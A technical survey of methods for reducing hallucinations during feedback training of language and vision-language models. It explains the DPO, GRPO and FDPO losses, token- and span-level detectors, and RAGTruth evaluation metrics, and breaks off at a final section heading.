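# Correcting hallucinations in model outputs during feedback training: from single tokens to whole responses

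## Hallucinations, training from feedback, and the size of a correction

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A vision-language model does the same but also takes an image as input. Their answers are often mostly right but include a few invented or wrong details, such as a false date in a biography or a dog that is not in the photograph. Such details are hallucinations, meaning content in an output that its source does not support. The source may be an image, a document or established fact. Faithfulness is the degree to which an output is free of hallucinations.

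Developers try to remove hallucinations partly through feedback training. After a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, people or other AI models assess its responses, and further training makes the responses they favour more probable. A judge is an AI model that checks claims or responses and supplies the labels or rewards. The granularity of a label or correction is the amount of text it covers, from one token to the whole response. Faithfulness cannot be the only aim, because a model that declines every question never hallucinates. Researchers therefore also track informativeness, which is how much relevant, supported content an output contains.

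The benchmark *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models in artificial environments whose true state the testers know. Frontier models made few errors about what they could observe directly, but they still hallucinated about earlier observations and the consequences of actions.

### Errors against a source and errors against the world

Whether a statement is a hallucination depends on the reference it is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model is shown a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want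 every evaluation to state what counts as true, which part of it the model could observe, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard, where a claim is a minimal statement that can be checked on its own.

Their scheme marks a claim as "unknown" where the reference does not settle it. Other checkers are stricter. In RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, human annotators mark anything the document does not support, so that a true statement can still count as a hallucination, as Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*

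The useful division for training is between errors against a supplied source and errors against world knowledge. Many papers call these "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but the meaning of "extrinsic" has changed. In earlier work on summarisation, an extrinsic hallucination was a statement that the source document could neither confirm nor refute. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and separates hallucination from factuality, which is correctness about the world. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is now factually wrong, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) reserves "faithfulness" for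 agreement with a given source.

Errors are easier to check against a supplied source, because the checker only has to decide whether a bounded text supports each claim. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a test of entailment, or even of overlap with the facts in the source, can sometimes expose the contradiction. Without a source, the checker needs outside knowledge, and Bang and colleagues observe that the relevant truth could be anywhere in the training data. Labels for document-based answers should therefore be cheaper and more reliable than labels for answers from memory, and a training method that works with document-based answers still needs to be tested on answers from memory.

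### An invented answer with one wrong date

In an invented example, a user gives a model a short local history and asks it to describe a bridge. The model answers in 100 tokens, as five sentences of 20 tokens each, counting every word or number as one token and ignoring punctuation. The second sentence reads: "The town council opened the bridge to road traffic on 4 June 1932 after nearly three years of building work." The history gives the opening date as 9 May 1931.

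The three tokens "4 June 1932" are the only hallucination in the answer. Another 47 tokens belong to claims that the history supports, seven of them about the building work in the same sentence and 40 in the other four sentences. The remaining 50 are neutral. Forty are connecting words that assert nothing checkable, and ten are the words that lead up to the wrong date. An error of this size is realistic, since *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average in a test on financial questions.

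### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Much feedback training starts from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The older way of using these pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which response people will prefer. It then trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward, while keeping it close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from the start of this training.

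Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response grows with the difference between the two rewards. If training maximises reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model, the best possible model satisfies

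$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt. It is therefore the same for both responses and vanishes from the difference between their rewards. What remains contains only the probabilities of the two models, and a standard classification loss can fit it to the pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

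Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the model in training, which has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model. The difference of their logarithms, $h(y)$, is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if it has made it less probable. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model in training close to the reference model. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $h$ is zero for both responses and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each step then pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, and pushes harder on pairs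 that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. DPO gives every term in that sum the same weight. If the bridge answer is the rejected response in a pair, the loss pushes down the probability of all 100 tokens, including the 97 that are not wrong. If it is the preferred response because the alternative had four wrong dates, the loss pushes up the probability of "4 June 1932" along with everything else.

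Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, measured how much accuracy this loses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on pairs of responses in which a judge had labelled every sentence as right or wrong. One version used plain DPO. The other used a mask to leave the wrong sentences in preferred responses and the right sentences in rejected ones out of the loss. On 177 test questions, the share of sentences without a hallucination was 49.19% before training, 68.44% after plain DPO and 77.53% with the mask, so plain DPO alone achieved 19 of the 28 points gained. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the test, which favours both trained versions. On FactScore, a separate measure of the proportion of correct facts, the mask's advantage shrank to about two points, 25.56% against 23.43%. The masked model also wrote more correct sentences than the plain one, 548 against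 447, so its higher scores didn't come from saying less.

### Reinforcement learning with one reward per response

Reinforcement learning trains a model on responses that it samples itself. A judge or an automatic check scores each response, and an update raises or lowers the probability of its tokens. The advantage is the signed number that sets the direction and strength of that change for each token. Credit assignment means deciding which parts of a response receive the reward or penalty.

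A common method is GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor, PPO, needed a second model of similar size to estimate how good a response one should expect. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. If their rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of token $t$ in response $i$ is

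$$\hat{A}_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. The position $t$ does not occur on the right-hand side, and every token in a response therefore receives the same value.

In a group of four responses about the bridge, three are free of hallucinations and get a reward of 1, while the fourth has the wrong date and gets 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and the faulty one has −1.73. That −1.73 applies to all 100 tokens of the faulty answer, so the wrong date receives 3% of the total penalty and the supported claims receive 47%. An answer with thirty wrong tokens in its place would also have an advantage of −1.73.

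The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages in groups where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. With seven clean answers and one faulty one, the penalty per token for the same wrong date would grow from −1.73 to −2.65. If every response in the group contains an error, all the rewards are equal and the comparison gives no direction for the update, even if the judge has clearly identified the errors.

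A single label is still useful despite these problems. A supported phrase is penalized in one group and credited in another, where it appears in a clean answer. Over many samples the two tend to offset each other, while the blame on wrong dates accumulates. The penalties and credits still add noise, so training needs more data. Length is a harder problem because it does not average out. More factual responses tend to be shorter, since they lack the false statements, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that DPO picks up on this pattern and produces much shorter answers. The paper addresses this by pairing only responses of similar length.

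The source of the responses also matters. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained. GRPO generates them during training, though they may lag the model by a few updates, whereas DPO usually uses pairs collected beforehand. Gu and colleagues reached their 77.53% with pairs sampled from the model they were about to train, compared with 59.43% for pairs from a different model. In a third run, the model could read a reference document while writing the preferred responses but not the rejected ones, and the score fell to 39.43%, below the untrained model's score. The resulting model wrote about three times as many sentences, most of them wrong. Training on answers the model could write only with the document may have taught it to assert more than it knew. Corrections that someone else writes for a model carry a similar risk.

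### Three choices of granularity

"Fine-grained" can describe three things in a training method. The unit of detection is the piece of text in which a person or a judge finds the error. The unit of correction is the piece for which someone writes a replacement, though many methods include no replacement text. The unit of credit is the piece that the loss rewards or penalizes. Each unit can be a token, a claim, a sentence, the whole response, or a span, which is a continuous stretch of text that some papers call a segment.

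A method can use different units of text for scoring, correction and training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* scores responses claim by claim, writes no corrections, and trains with DPO on whole responses. In *RLHF-V* (2023), by Yu, Yao and colleagues, people rewrite the wrong spans, and the loss covers the whole response with extra weight on the edited tokens.

The wrong date in the bridge answer shows how much the unit of correction matters, even when detection is perfect and the loss is plain DPO. In each case below, the original answer is the rejected response and the corrected answer is the preferred one.

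| Correction | Tokens replaced | Wrong tokens among them | Identical tokens before the first change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token edit | 3 | 3 (100%) | 30 |
| Sentence rewrite | 20 | 3 (15%) | 20 |
| Full rewrite | 100 | 3 (3%) | 0 |

A token edit changes only the date, from "4 June 1932" to "9 May 1931". The first 30 tokens are the same in both responses and follow the same text, so their terms in the DPO loss cancel exactly. The 67 tokens after the date are also the same, but they follow a different date, so their terms cancel only approximately. Nearly all the training signal therefore falls on the date. A small correction can thus assign credit precisely, even though the loss compares only whole responses.

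DPO has a known weakness with such near-identical pairs. It rewards only the gap in probability between the two responses, which can widen while both become less probable if the rejected one falls faster. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of a Polish language model, warns that plain DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response, especially when the two differ little. The model's developers used a variant, DPO-Positive, to counter this.

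A sentence rewrite might read, "After nearly three years of building work the town council opened the bridge to road traffic on 9 May 1931." This corrects the date but also changes the word order, and the loss favours both changes because nothing in the pair marks which one was the correction.

A full rewrite is a new answer of about 100 tokens that includes the correct date. It may also rearrange the facts, drop a supported claim or add a new one that someone has to check, and the loss treats all of these changes as part of the improvement. A full rewrite is more useful when other parts of the answer depend on the error. If a later sentence of the bridge answer had relied on the year 1932, a token edit would have corrected the date but left reasoning that no longer fit it.

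## Finding the wrong part of an answer

When we compared corrections to the bridge answer, we assumed that someone had already found the wrong date. Automatic detectors search for such errors in several ways. A claim checker restates the answer as separate claims and looks up each one. A token detector scores every token, and a span detector quotes the passages that seem wrong. Other detectors judge whole sentences. HSA-DPO, a training method for vision-language models, uses a detector of this kind.

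### Checking claims one at a time

A claim checker takes a question, an answer and, where one exists, a source document, and returns a list of the answer's claims with a verdict on each. Researchers often evaluate long answers this way because a short claim is easier to check than a paragraph, and separate verdicts make errors easier to locate. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) points out that researchers seldom specify exactly how to split the answer or verify the claims.

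*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes one procedure for splitting a sentence into claims. A language model first checks whether the sentence contains anything verifiable, and stops if it doesn't. It then rewrites the sentence so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with "the bridge". If the surrounding text doesn't make clear what "it" refers to, the model returns "Cannot be decontextualized" and stops. Otherwise, the model identifies the relationships in the sentence and writes out the claims.

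The second sentence of the bridge answer might yield three claims: that the town council opened the bridge to road traffic, that this happened on 4 June 1932, and that the building work took nearly three years. The checker then collects evidence for each claim from the supplied history or, if there is no document, from a search. A judge compares each claim with its evidence. Some systems then combine the verdicts, so that a statement counts as true only if all its parts are true. Training can also use the separate verdicts directly, but they apply to rewritten claims and not to the words of the answer, so a method that penalizes tokens must map each false claim back onto the text, as BALTO does.

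Splitting an answer into separate claims can change its meaning. Suppose the answer had said that the council opened the bridge because the old ferry had sunk. A checker might split this into "the council opened the bridge" and "the old ferry had sunk". Both can be true even if the history gives another reason for the bridge. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) warns that after a bad split like this one, even perfect checking of the parts can produce a wrong verdict on the whole. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a conflict between isolating a fact, which removes its context, and making it understandable, which requires putting that context back. It proposes keeping the split but judging whether the evidence establishes the full original claim. This still misses half-truths, where the checker sees a passage that supports the claim but not another that undermines it.

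It is less clear how much damage bad splits do. Researchers examined 120 randomly chosen segments by hand for *VetScore* (2026), a checker for answers to veterinary questions, and found problems in 11. Five splits had slightly changed the meaning, and two had left a reference, such as a pronoun, unresolved. When the researchers corrected poor splits and ran the checker again, the scores of the affected segments changed by 0.07 on average, and the average over all 120 changed by only 0.006. Such errors may hardly matter in an evaluation that averages over many claims. They matter more in training, because when a split changes a claim's meaning, the penalty falls on words that were right.

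Whether splitting a claim into parts helps also depends on the evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested splitting on real-world claims for which people had annotated evidence for every part. Verdicts improved when each part came with its own evidence and a reliable label. With coarser evidence or noisy labels, splitting made no difference to the verdicts or made them worse. A checker that treats every sentence as a factual claim can also penalize a model unfairly for examples and hypothetical cases. *DecMetrics* (2025) addresses this problem with a separate test of whether a claim is verifiable.

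The checker may also find no evidence either way. In the dataset of *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators label such a sentence "Not Mentioned" rather than "Contradicted", but both labels count as unfaithful. That is reasonable when the model had to answer from a supplied document. In an open search, finding nothing may mean that the model invented the claim, that the search was poor, or that nobody wrote the fact down. If the judge counts every such claim as false, the model learns to avoid obscure truths, but if the judge ignores these claims, the model remains free to invent ones that are too obscure to look up.

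### RAGTruth and the F1 score

To test a detector that flags wrong words, researchers need answers in which someone has already marked them. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) write in *CORTEX* that they know of only one public collection of document-based answers with human marks fine enough for token-level tests, *RAGTruth* (2024). Six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, generated its answers while summarising texts, answering questions and describing structured data. *LUMINA* (2025) reports that the collection has 15,090 training examples and 2,700 test examples.

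The annotators sorted each marked span by whether it conflicts with the document or merely has no basis in it, and whether the error is evident or subtle. In the question-answering part, 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 51.2% of those from the smallest Llama 2 model contain at least one marked span, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). These models are several generations old, and newer ones may make different mistakes. *LEMON* (2026) adds answers from three later models, with a judge in place of the human annotators. The judge quotes the spans it finds unsupported, and a program discards any quotation that doesn't match the answer word for word, so an error the judge noticed but misquoted is treated as clean text.

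The usual scores for marked text are precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the detector's marked text that is really wrong. Recall is the share of the wrong text that the detector marked. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, compute them over characters. If $S^*$ is the set of character positions that the annotators marked and $\hat{S}$ the set that the detector marked, then

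$$P=\frac{|\hat{S}\cap S^*|}{|\hat{S}|},\qquad R=\frac{|\hat{S}\cap S^*|}{|S^*|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,|\hat{S}\cap S^*|}{|\hat{S}|+|S^*|}.$$

In the bridge answer, the annotators would mark "4 June 1932", which is 11 characters including spaces. Suppose a detector marks "opened the bridge to road traffic on 4 June 1932", which is 48 characters. It has found the whole error, so recall is 11/11, or 1, but precision is only 11/48, about 0.23, and F1 is 22/59, about 0.37. If the detector had included only the extra word "on", it would have marked 14 characters and F1 would have been 22/25, or 0.88. With the same three extra characters beside a 100-character error, F1 would be about 0.99. Small boundary mistakes therefore lower F1 more when the errors are short, such as names, dates and numbers.

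Annotators can also mark too much text. They often mark a whole phrase that contains the error instead of the error alone, as *Enoki* (2026) illustrates with examples from another dataset. F1 stays the same if the detector's and annotator's marked text are swapped, so a detector that marked only the date would score 0.37 against an annotator who marked all 48 characters.

Annotators miss errors too. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth with a refined set of labels and finds 1,546 cases where the two disagree. In 676 of them, the original had no marked span. About a quarter of the newly added spans concern numbers or logic. The refined labels may also contain mistakes, but where they correctly mark an error that the original missed, a detector that finds it loses precision when scored on the original RAGTruth.

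### Three token detectors and where their labels come from

A token detector needs training examples with a label on every token, which people rarely supply. *TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) made such examples by adding errors to correct image captions. A language model was given a caption and told to make the smallest edit that would make it false in one of eight ways, such as changing a colour, a count or a position. Another prompt checked that the new caption was not just a paraphrase. A program then compared the two captions and labelled the changed tokens as bad and the rest as good. This takes little effort, but neither prompt involved the image, so an edit that happened to be true would still count as an error.

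The detector is a vision-language model with one added layer. It reads the image, the prompt and the response, and the layer turns the model's internal state at each token into a probability that the token is good. The detector flags any token whose probability is below 0.5. The version built on PaliGemma, a model with 3 billion parameters, labelled 98.6% of tokens correctly. However, more than 95% of the tokens were good, so even a detector that flagged nothing would have scored above 95%.

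Average precision is more informative here. It averages the precision at successive points down a list of tokens ranked by score, so a detector does better when it puts the wrong tokens at the top. On wrong tokens, Fu and colleagues report an average precision of 41.3% with PaliGemma and 45.7% with a larger Llama model, compared with 19.7% for prompted GPT-4o. The test captions came from the same editing procedure as the training data, which favours the trained detectors.

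A smaller experiment used 800 GPT-4V captions that had not been deliberately damaged, and the detector flagged 25 of them. When GPT-4V received the marks and a request to correct itself, it revised 21 captions, and human annotators judged 12 of them better and two worse. Without the marks, it revised 15, of which two were better and two worse. Three human annotators took an average of 33 seconds to fix a caption with the marks and 111 seconds without them, but the experiment did not compare the quality of their corrections.

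Deliberately created errors may be less varied than the ones models make on their own. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* and collect natural errors for their detector, TokenHD. Their material is mostly mathematics, so "hallucination" includes faulty reasoning steps, and there is often no source document to check the answer against. GPT-4o-mini writes two solutions to each problem, then four other models act as critics and quote the fragments they find wrong.

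Critics often misquote the solution, and on average only 64% of their fragments matched it exactly. *LEMON* discards fragments that don't match. Min and colleagues instead ask another model to restore the original wording, in up to three rounds, which raises the share of exact matches to 98%. They label every token that overlaps a fragment 1 and every other token 0. They average these labels over repeated critiques and then over the four critics, giving more weight to critics that agree better with the reference labels, which come from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3. The weighted average reached a token-level F1 of 78.2 out of 100 against the reference labels, compared with 60.2 for a plain average.

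The detector learns to predict these averaged labels. Since few tokens are wrong, its training loss weights wrong tokens by the share of clean tokens in the solution, and clean tokens by the share of wrong ones. With three wrong tokens in 100, as in the bridge answer, each wrong token has a weight of 0.97 and each clean one a weight of 0.03, so the three wrong tokens together count as much as the other 97.

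On Math-500, a set of mathematical problems, the largest TokenHD model (8 billion parameters) scored an F1 of 64.6 on solutions that contained errors, compared with 49.4 before this training and 71.4 for o4-mini, the best of the four critics. In solutions without errors, TokenHD correctly left 98.7% of tokens unmarked. All these figures measure agreement with reference labels from GPT-5 and o3. Human raters, with help from another AI model, gave the labels for mathematics and science 4.63 out of 5. This suggests the labels are sound, but the F1 scores still don't measure agreement with people.

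TokenHD did much worse on unfamiliar text. Its F1 on mathematics fell to 41.4 on solutions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. On two sets of programming problems, its F1 was 49.4 and 41.3 for solutions by GPT-4o-mini, and below 28 on both sets for solutions by Gemini. Adding programming examples and solutions by Gemini to the training data raised all four programming scores by more than 24 points, but raised the score on Gemini's mathematics solutions only to 42.5. A detector trained on one model's mistakes may therefore need new labels for a different model, or for the same model as its mistakes change during feedback training.

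CORTEX learns from human labels, the marked spans in the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Furumai and colleagues start from the idea that a supplied document should affect a supported token more coherently than an invented one. They run the finished answer through an open model twice, once with the document in front of it and once without. At each answer token $i$ they take the model's internal representation, a long list of numbers, and subtract one version from the other:

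$$\Delta h_i=h_i^{\text{ref}}-h_i^{\text{no-ref}}.$$

A later part of an answer may rest on a fact that the model has already copied from the document, so the document's direct effect on that part can be small. To allow for this, CORTEX also computes

$$c_i=\Delta h_i-\sum_{j<i}\alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to the earlier answer token $j$. A small classifier reads both lists and gives the token a score between 0 and 1. It has to learn from the labelled spans which changes indicate support, since a document that contradicts a date may also change how the model represents it.

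A smoothing step then makes neighbouring tokens more likely to share a label, as they do in human marks. The token-level tests use a 99.3% chance that each token has the same label as the one before it. This suits long spans better than short ones. If the surrounding tokens all score near zero, each token in a three-token error needs a raw score of about 0.96 before the error's smoothed score passes one half.

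With Qwen3-8B as the open model, CORTEX had an average precision of 0.594 on RAGTruth questions, compared with 0.458 for the best of five other methods. The differences $\Delta h$ alone reached 0.473, correcting for earlier tokens raised this to 0.534, and smoothing raised it to 0.594. Furumai and colleagues also report that a random hallucinated token scored higher than a random clean one 94% of the time. CORTEX cannot check answers given from memory. It can analyse answers from closed models, because it only needs the internal states of the open model that processes them.

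### A span detector trained on its own F1 score

SOPO trains a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters to read a document and an answer, reason in numbered steps, and list the hallucinated spans. The reward is the F1 from the formula above, with one addition for clean answers:

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if neither the detector nor the annotators marked anything,}\\ F_1(\hat{S},S^*) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

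An empty list therefore earns 1 on a clean answer and 0 on a faulty one, and any mark on a clean answer earns 0. The reward gives partial credit, so the wide mark around the bridge date would still earn 0.37. However, it combines finding the error, marking all of it and drawing the boundary well into one number. On hard examples, every attempt in a GRPO group may earn 0, in which case the detector learns nothing from that group.

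Dong and colleagues deal with these hard examples by adding a teacher, a larger model that is given the correct spans but must not reveal them. After an attempt with a low reward, the teacher provides a hint, which often identifies the step where the reasoning went wrong and includes a guiding question. The detector then tries again, up to six attempts in all. To stop the detector from relying on hints, its reward is the average over all its attempts, reduced by 20% for each attempt after the first. For example, two attempts that score 0.6 and 0.7 average 0.65, which is reduced to 0.52. After training, the detector answers once, without the teacher.

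On the RAGTruth test set, SOPO had an F1 of 63.3, with a precision of 67.3 and a recall of 59.8. So about a third of the text it marked was not in the human labels, and it missed about two fifths of the text that humans had labeled.

| Method on the RAGTruth test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| Same model, plain GRPO | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| LettuceDetect-Large, an earlier detector | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
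| o3 with a prompt | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5 with a prompt | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |

GPT-5 found more of the human-marked text than SOPO did, but it also marked much more text that the annotators had not. Some of this extra text may be real errors that the annotators missed, and some may come from marking wider spans around errors than the annotators did. The trained detectors have learned how these particular annotators mark errors, while a prompted model has had no such training.

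Dong and colleagues ran each finished detector ten times, and SOPO beat plain GRPO by an average of 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.6. They did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so part of the gap could be luck in a single training run. LettuceDetect-Large scored slightly higher than SOPO on question answering, 64.4 to 63.9, and RL4HS, a 14-billion-parameter detector from an earlier project, led on summaries, ahead of SOPO by 57.6 to 55.7.

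The overall scores for RL4HS are reconstructions. Its developers used 875 of the 900 test questions and averaged the three task scores equally, whereas the standard method pools all marked characters before computing F1. Their 7-billion-parameter detector scores 55.9 with equal averaging, and Dong and colleagues recalculated its score as 56.9.

Short errors remained difficult. The teacher's dialogue helped least on the very shortest spans, typically a wrong number or date (such as the bridge date), where it brought little benefit over plain GRPO. On slightly longer phrases with a subtle logical error, it raised the average F1 from 0.31 to 0.56.

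### Whether smaller units make detection more accurate

The main scores of the four detectors cannot settle this question, because each comes from a different test.

| Detector | Test material | Source of the reference labels | Measure | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR, by Fu and colleagues | Deliberately damaged image captions | Comparison with the original caption | Average precision on wrong tokens | 41.3–45.7 |
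| TokenHD, by Min and colleagues | Faulty solutions to Math-500 problems | GPT-5 and o3 | Token F1 | 64.6 |
| CORTEX, by Furumai and colleagues | RAGTruth, questions only | People | Average precision on wrong tokens | 54.7–59.4 |
| SOPO, by Dong and colleagues | RAGTruth, all three tasks | People | Character F1 | 63.3 |

Even CORTEX and SOPO, which share a dataset, cover different tasks and use different measures. Hallucination rates also depend on the unit counted. The bridge answer has a rate of 3% by tokens, 20% by sentences and 100% by responses. When Fu and colleagues used their detector to compare models on 800 images, GPT-4o had the lowest rate by tokens, while Llama 3.2 90B had the lowest by sentences and by responses.

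In an early comparison from 2024, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Fine-Grained Verifiers*) scored single words and whole sentences from the same captions. They had LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, caption 5,000 random images from COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used an existing benchmark, CHAIR, to identify which objects in each caption were really in the image. They then used the model's own vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers, to measure how well the word naming an object matched the image, and how well a whole sentence did.

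The scores for single words were generally lower for hallucinated objects than for real ones. The sentence scores largely overlapped, with both groups peaking between 60 and 70, which makes sense because one invented object changes a sentence's score only a little if the rest fits the image. Cui and colleagues plotted these distributions but reported no error rate for a detector that would use either score. They also found no correlation between the sentence scores and two standard measures of caption quality, BLEU and ROUGE (r = −0.01 for both). Since BLEU and ROUGE count the words a caption shares with a reference text, this result is only weak evidence about hallucinations. The experiment covers only objects, and a similarity score that works for "dog" may not work for positions ("left of") or counts ("three").

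Min and colleagues compared TokenHD with a larger model that scores whole steps of a mathematical solution. They gave every token in a step that step's score, and TokenHD did better by 30 to 57 points on five test sets. Both models were tested on the same datasets with the same measure, but the conversion puts the step-level model at a large disadvantage. In the bridge answer, a perfect sentence detector would mark all 20 tokens of the faulty sentence, though only three are wrong, and its token F1 would be 6/23, or 0.26. The result shows that step scores are a poor substitute for token scores, but not that the step-level model was worse at recognising faulty steps.

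A fairer test is to compare how well detectors trained on different units judge whether an answer contains any error. Fu and colleagues trained two detectors on the same captions, one with a label on every token and one with a single label per response. On whole responses, the token-trained detector was right 83.1% of the time and the other 81.1%, or 88.2% and 86.7% with the larger Llama model. Furumai and colleagues scored each answer by its highest token score and compared this approach with methods trained on whole answers. On RAGTruth questions, the token-based approach had higher average precision with one open model (0.760 against 0.668), about the same with another, and lower with the third (0.689 against 0.733).

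Reinforcement learning raised SOPO's span-level F1 from 58.7 to 63.3, but its response-level F1 only from 84.7 to 84.8. Marking the wrong words more precisely therefore barely helped it decide whether an answer contained an error. That precision matters to a training method that corrects or penalizes the marked words, but much less to one that only sorts whole answers into better and worse.

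## Training on marked or edited spans

Plain DPO cannot use marks that show which words in a response are wrong, so training on them requires a different loss. FDPO raises or lowers the probability of each marked chunk separately. RLHF-V pairs a response with a copy in which people have rewritten the wrong parts, and gives the rewritten words extra weight. Mask-DPO compares two different responses but leaves some of their sentences out of the loss. All three work offline, on a fixed set of responses labelled in advance.

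### FDPO and the M-HalDetect labels

Fine-grained DPO (FDPO) dates from 2023. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) used it to train on their own dataset, M-HalDetect. For this dataset, the vision-language model InstructBLIP generated four descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO photographs. Ten annotators, who had to score at least 85% on example tasks to qualify, split the 16,000 descriptions into chunks, often shorter than a sentence, and labelled each chunk.

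A chunk is "accurate" if its objects are in the picture and its descriptions and relationships match what the picture shows. It is "inaccurate" if it names an absent object, describes a real one wrongly or draws an implausible conclusion. "Analysis" covers subjective remarks that the picture can't confirm, such as the mood of a street, and "unsure" is a last resort. Annotators could skip a few words in a crowded sentence, and skipped words counted as accurate.

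These labels don't form preference pairs, since each description stands alone. FDPO therefore treats every chunk as its own training example. Let $y$ be the chunk and $x$ everything before it, including the image, the prompt and the earlier text. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta k)\big],\qquad k=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } c=1\\ -r & \text{if } c=0\end{cases},\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

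Training raises the probability of accurate chunks, which have $c=1$, and lowers the probability of inaccurate chunks, which have $c=0$. Neutral chunks do not enter the loss. On the bridge answer, with perfect marks, FDPO would lower the probability of the three tokens in the date and raise the probability of the other 97.

The push on a chunk's probability weakens as the probability moves in the intended direction. As in DPO, the loss starts at about 0.69. Gunjal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so when a wrong chunk has become about 55 times less probable than under the reference model, its loss has fallen to 0.13 and the push to about a quarter of its original strength.

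In DPO, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. FDPO scores each chunk separately, so the term doesn't cancel, and FDPO omits it. FDPO then trains the model to make good chunks more probable than they are under the reference model, and bad chunks less probable.

To test the result, annotators marked new descriptions of 50 other COCO images, and the score was the share of words that were accurate, excluding analysis. When InstructBLIP always chose the most probable next token, it scored 71% before training and 83% after FDPO. The share of inaccurate words therefore fell from 29% to 17%, the 41% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. With random sampling, the trained model scored 75%.

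Those results come from a version that treated analysis as neutral. A second version, which penalized analysis along with the errors, scored 70%, or 58% with random sampling. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that this happened because InstructBLIP often ended a description with a sentence of analysis. Training made that sentence less probable, so the model continued past the point where its descriptions were accurate.

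The experiment did not include a model trained with plain DPO, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the small chunks. Gunjal and colleagues also used the same labels to train a reward model that scores sentences, and used it to pick the best of several InstructBLIP descriptions. The best of 16 scored 82%, which FDPO matched while generating only one description, and the best of 64 scored 87%. However, the score does not measure how much a description covers, and Gunjal and colleagues noticed that the trained model's descriptions had become slightly more generic.

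### What a mark leaves out

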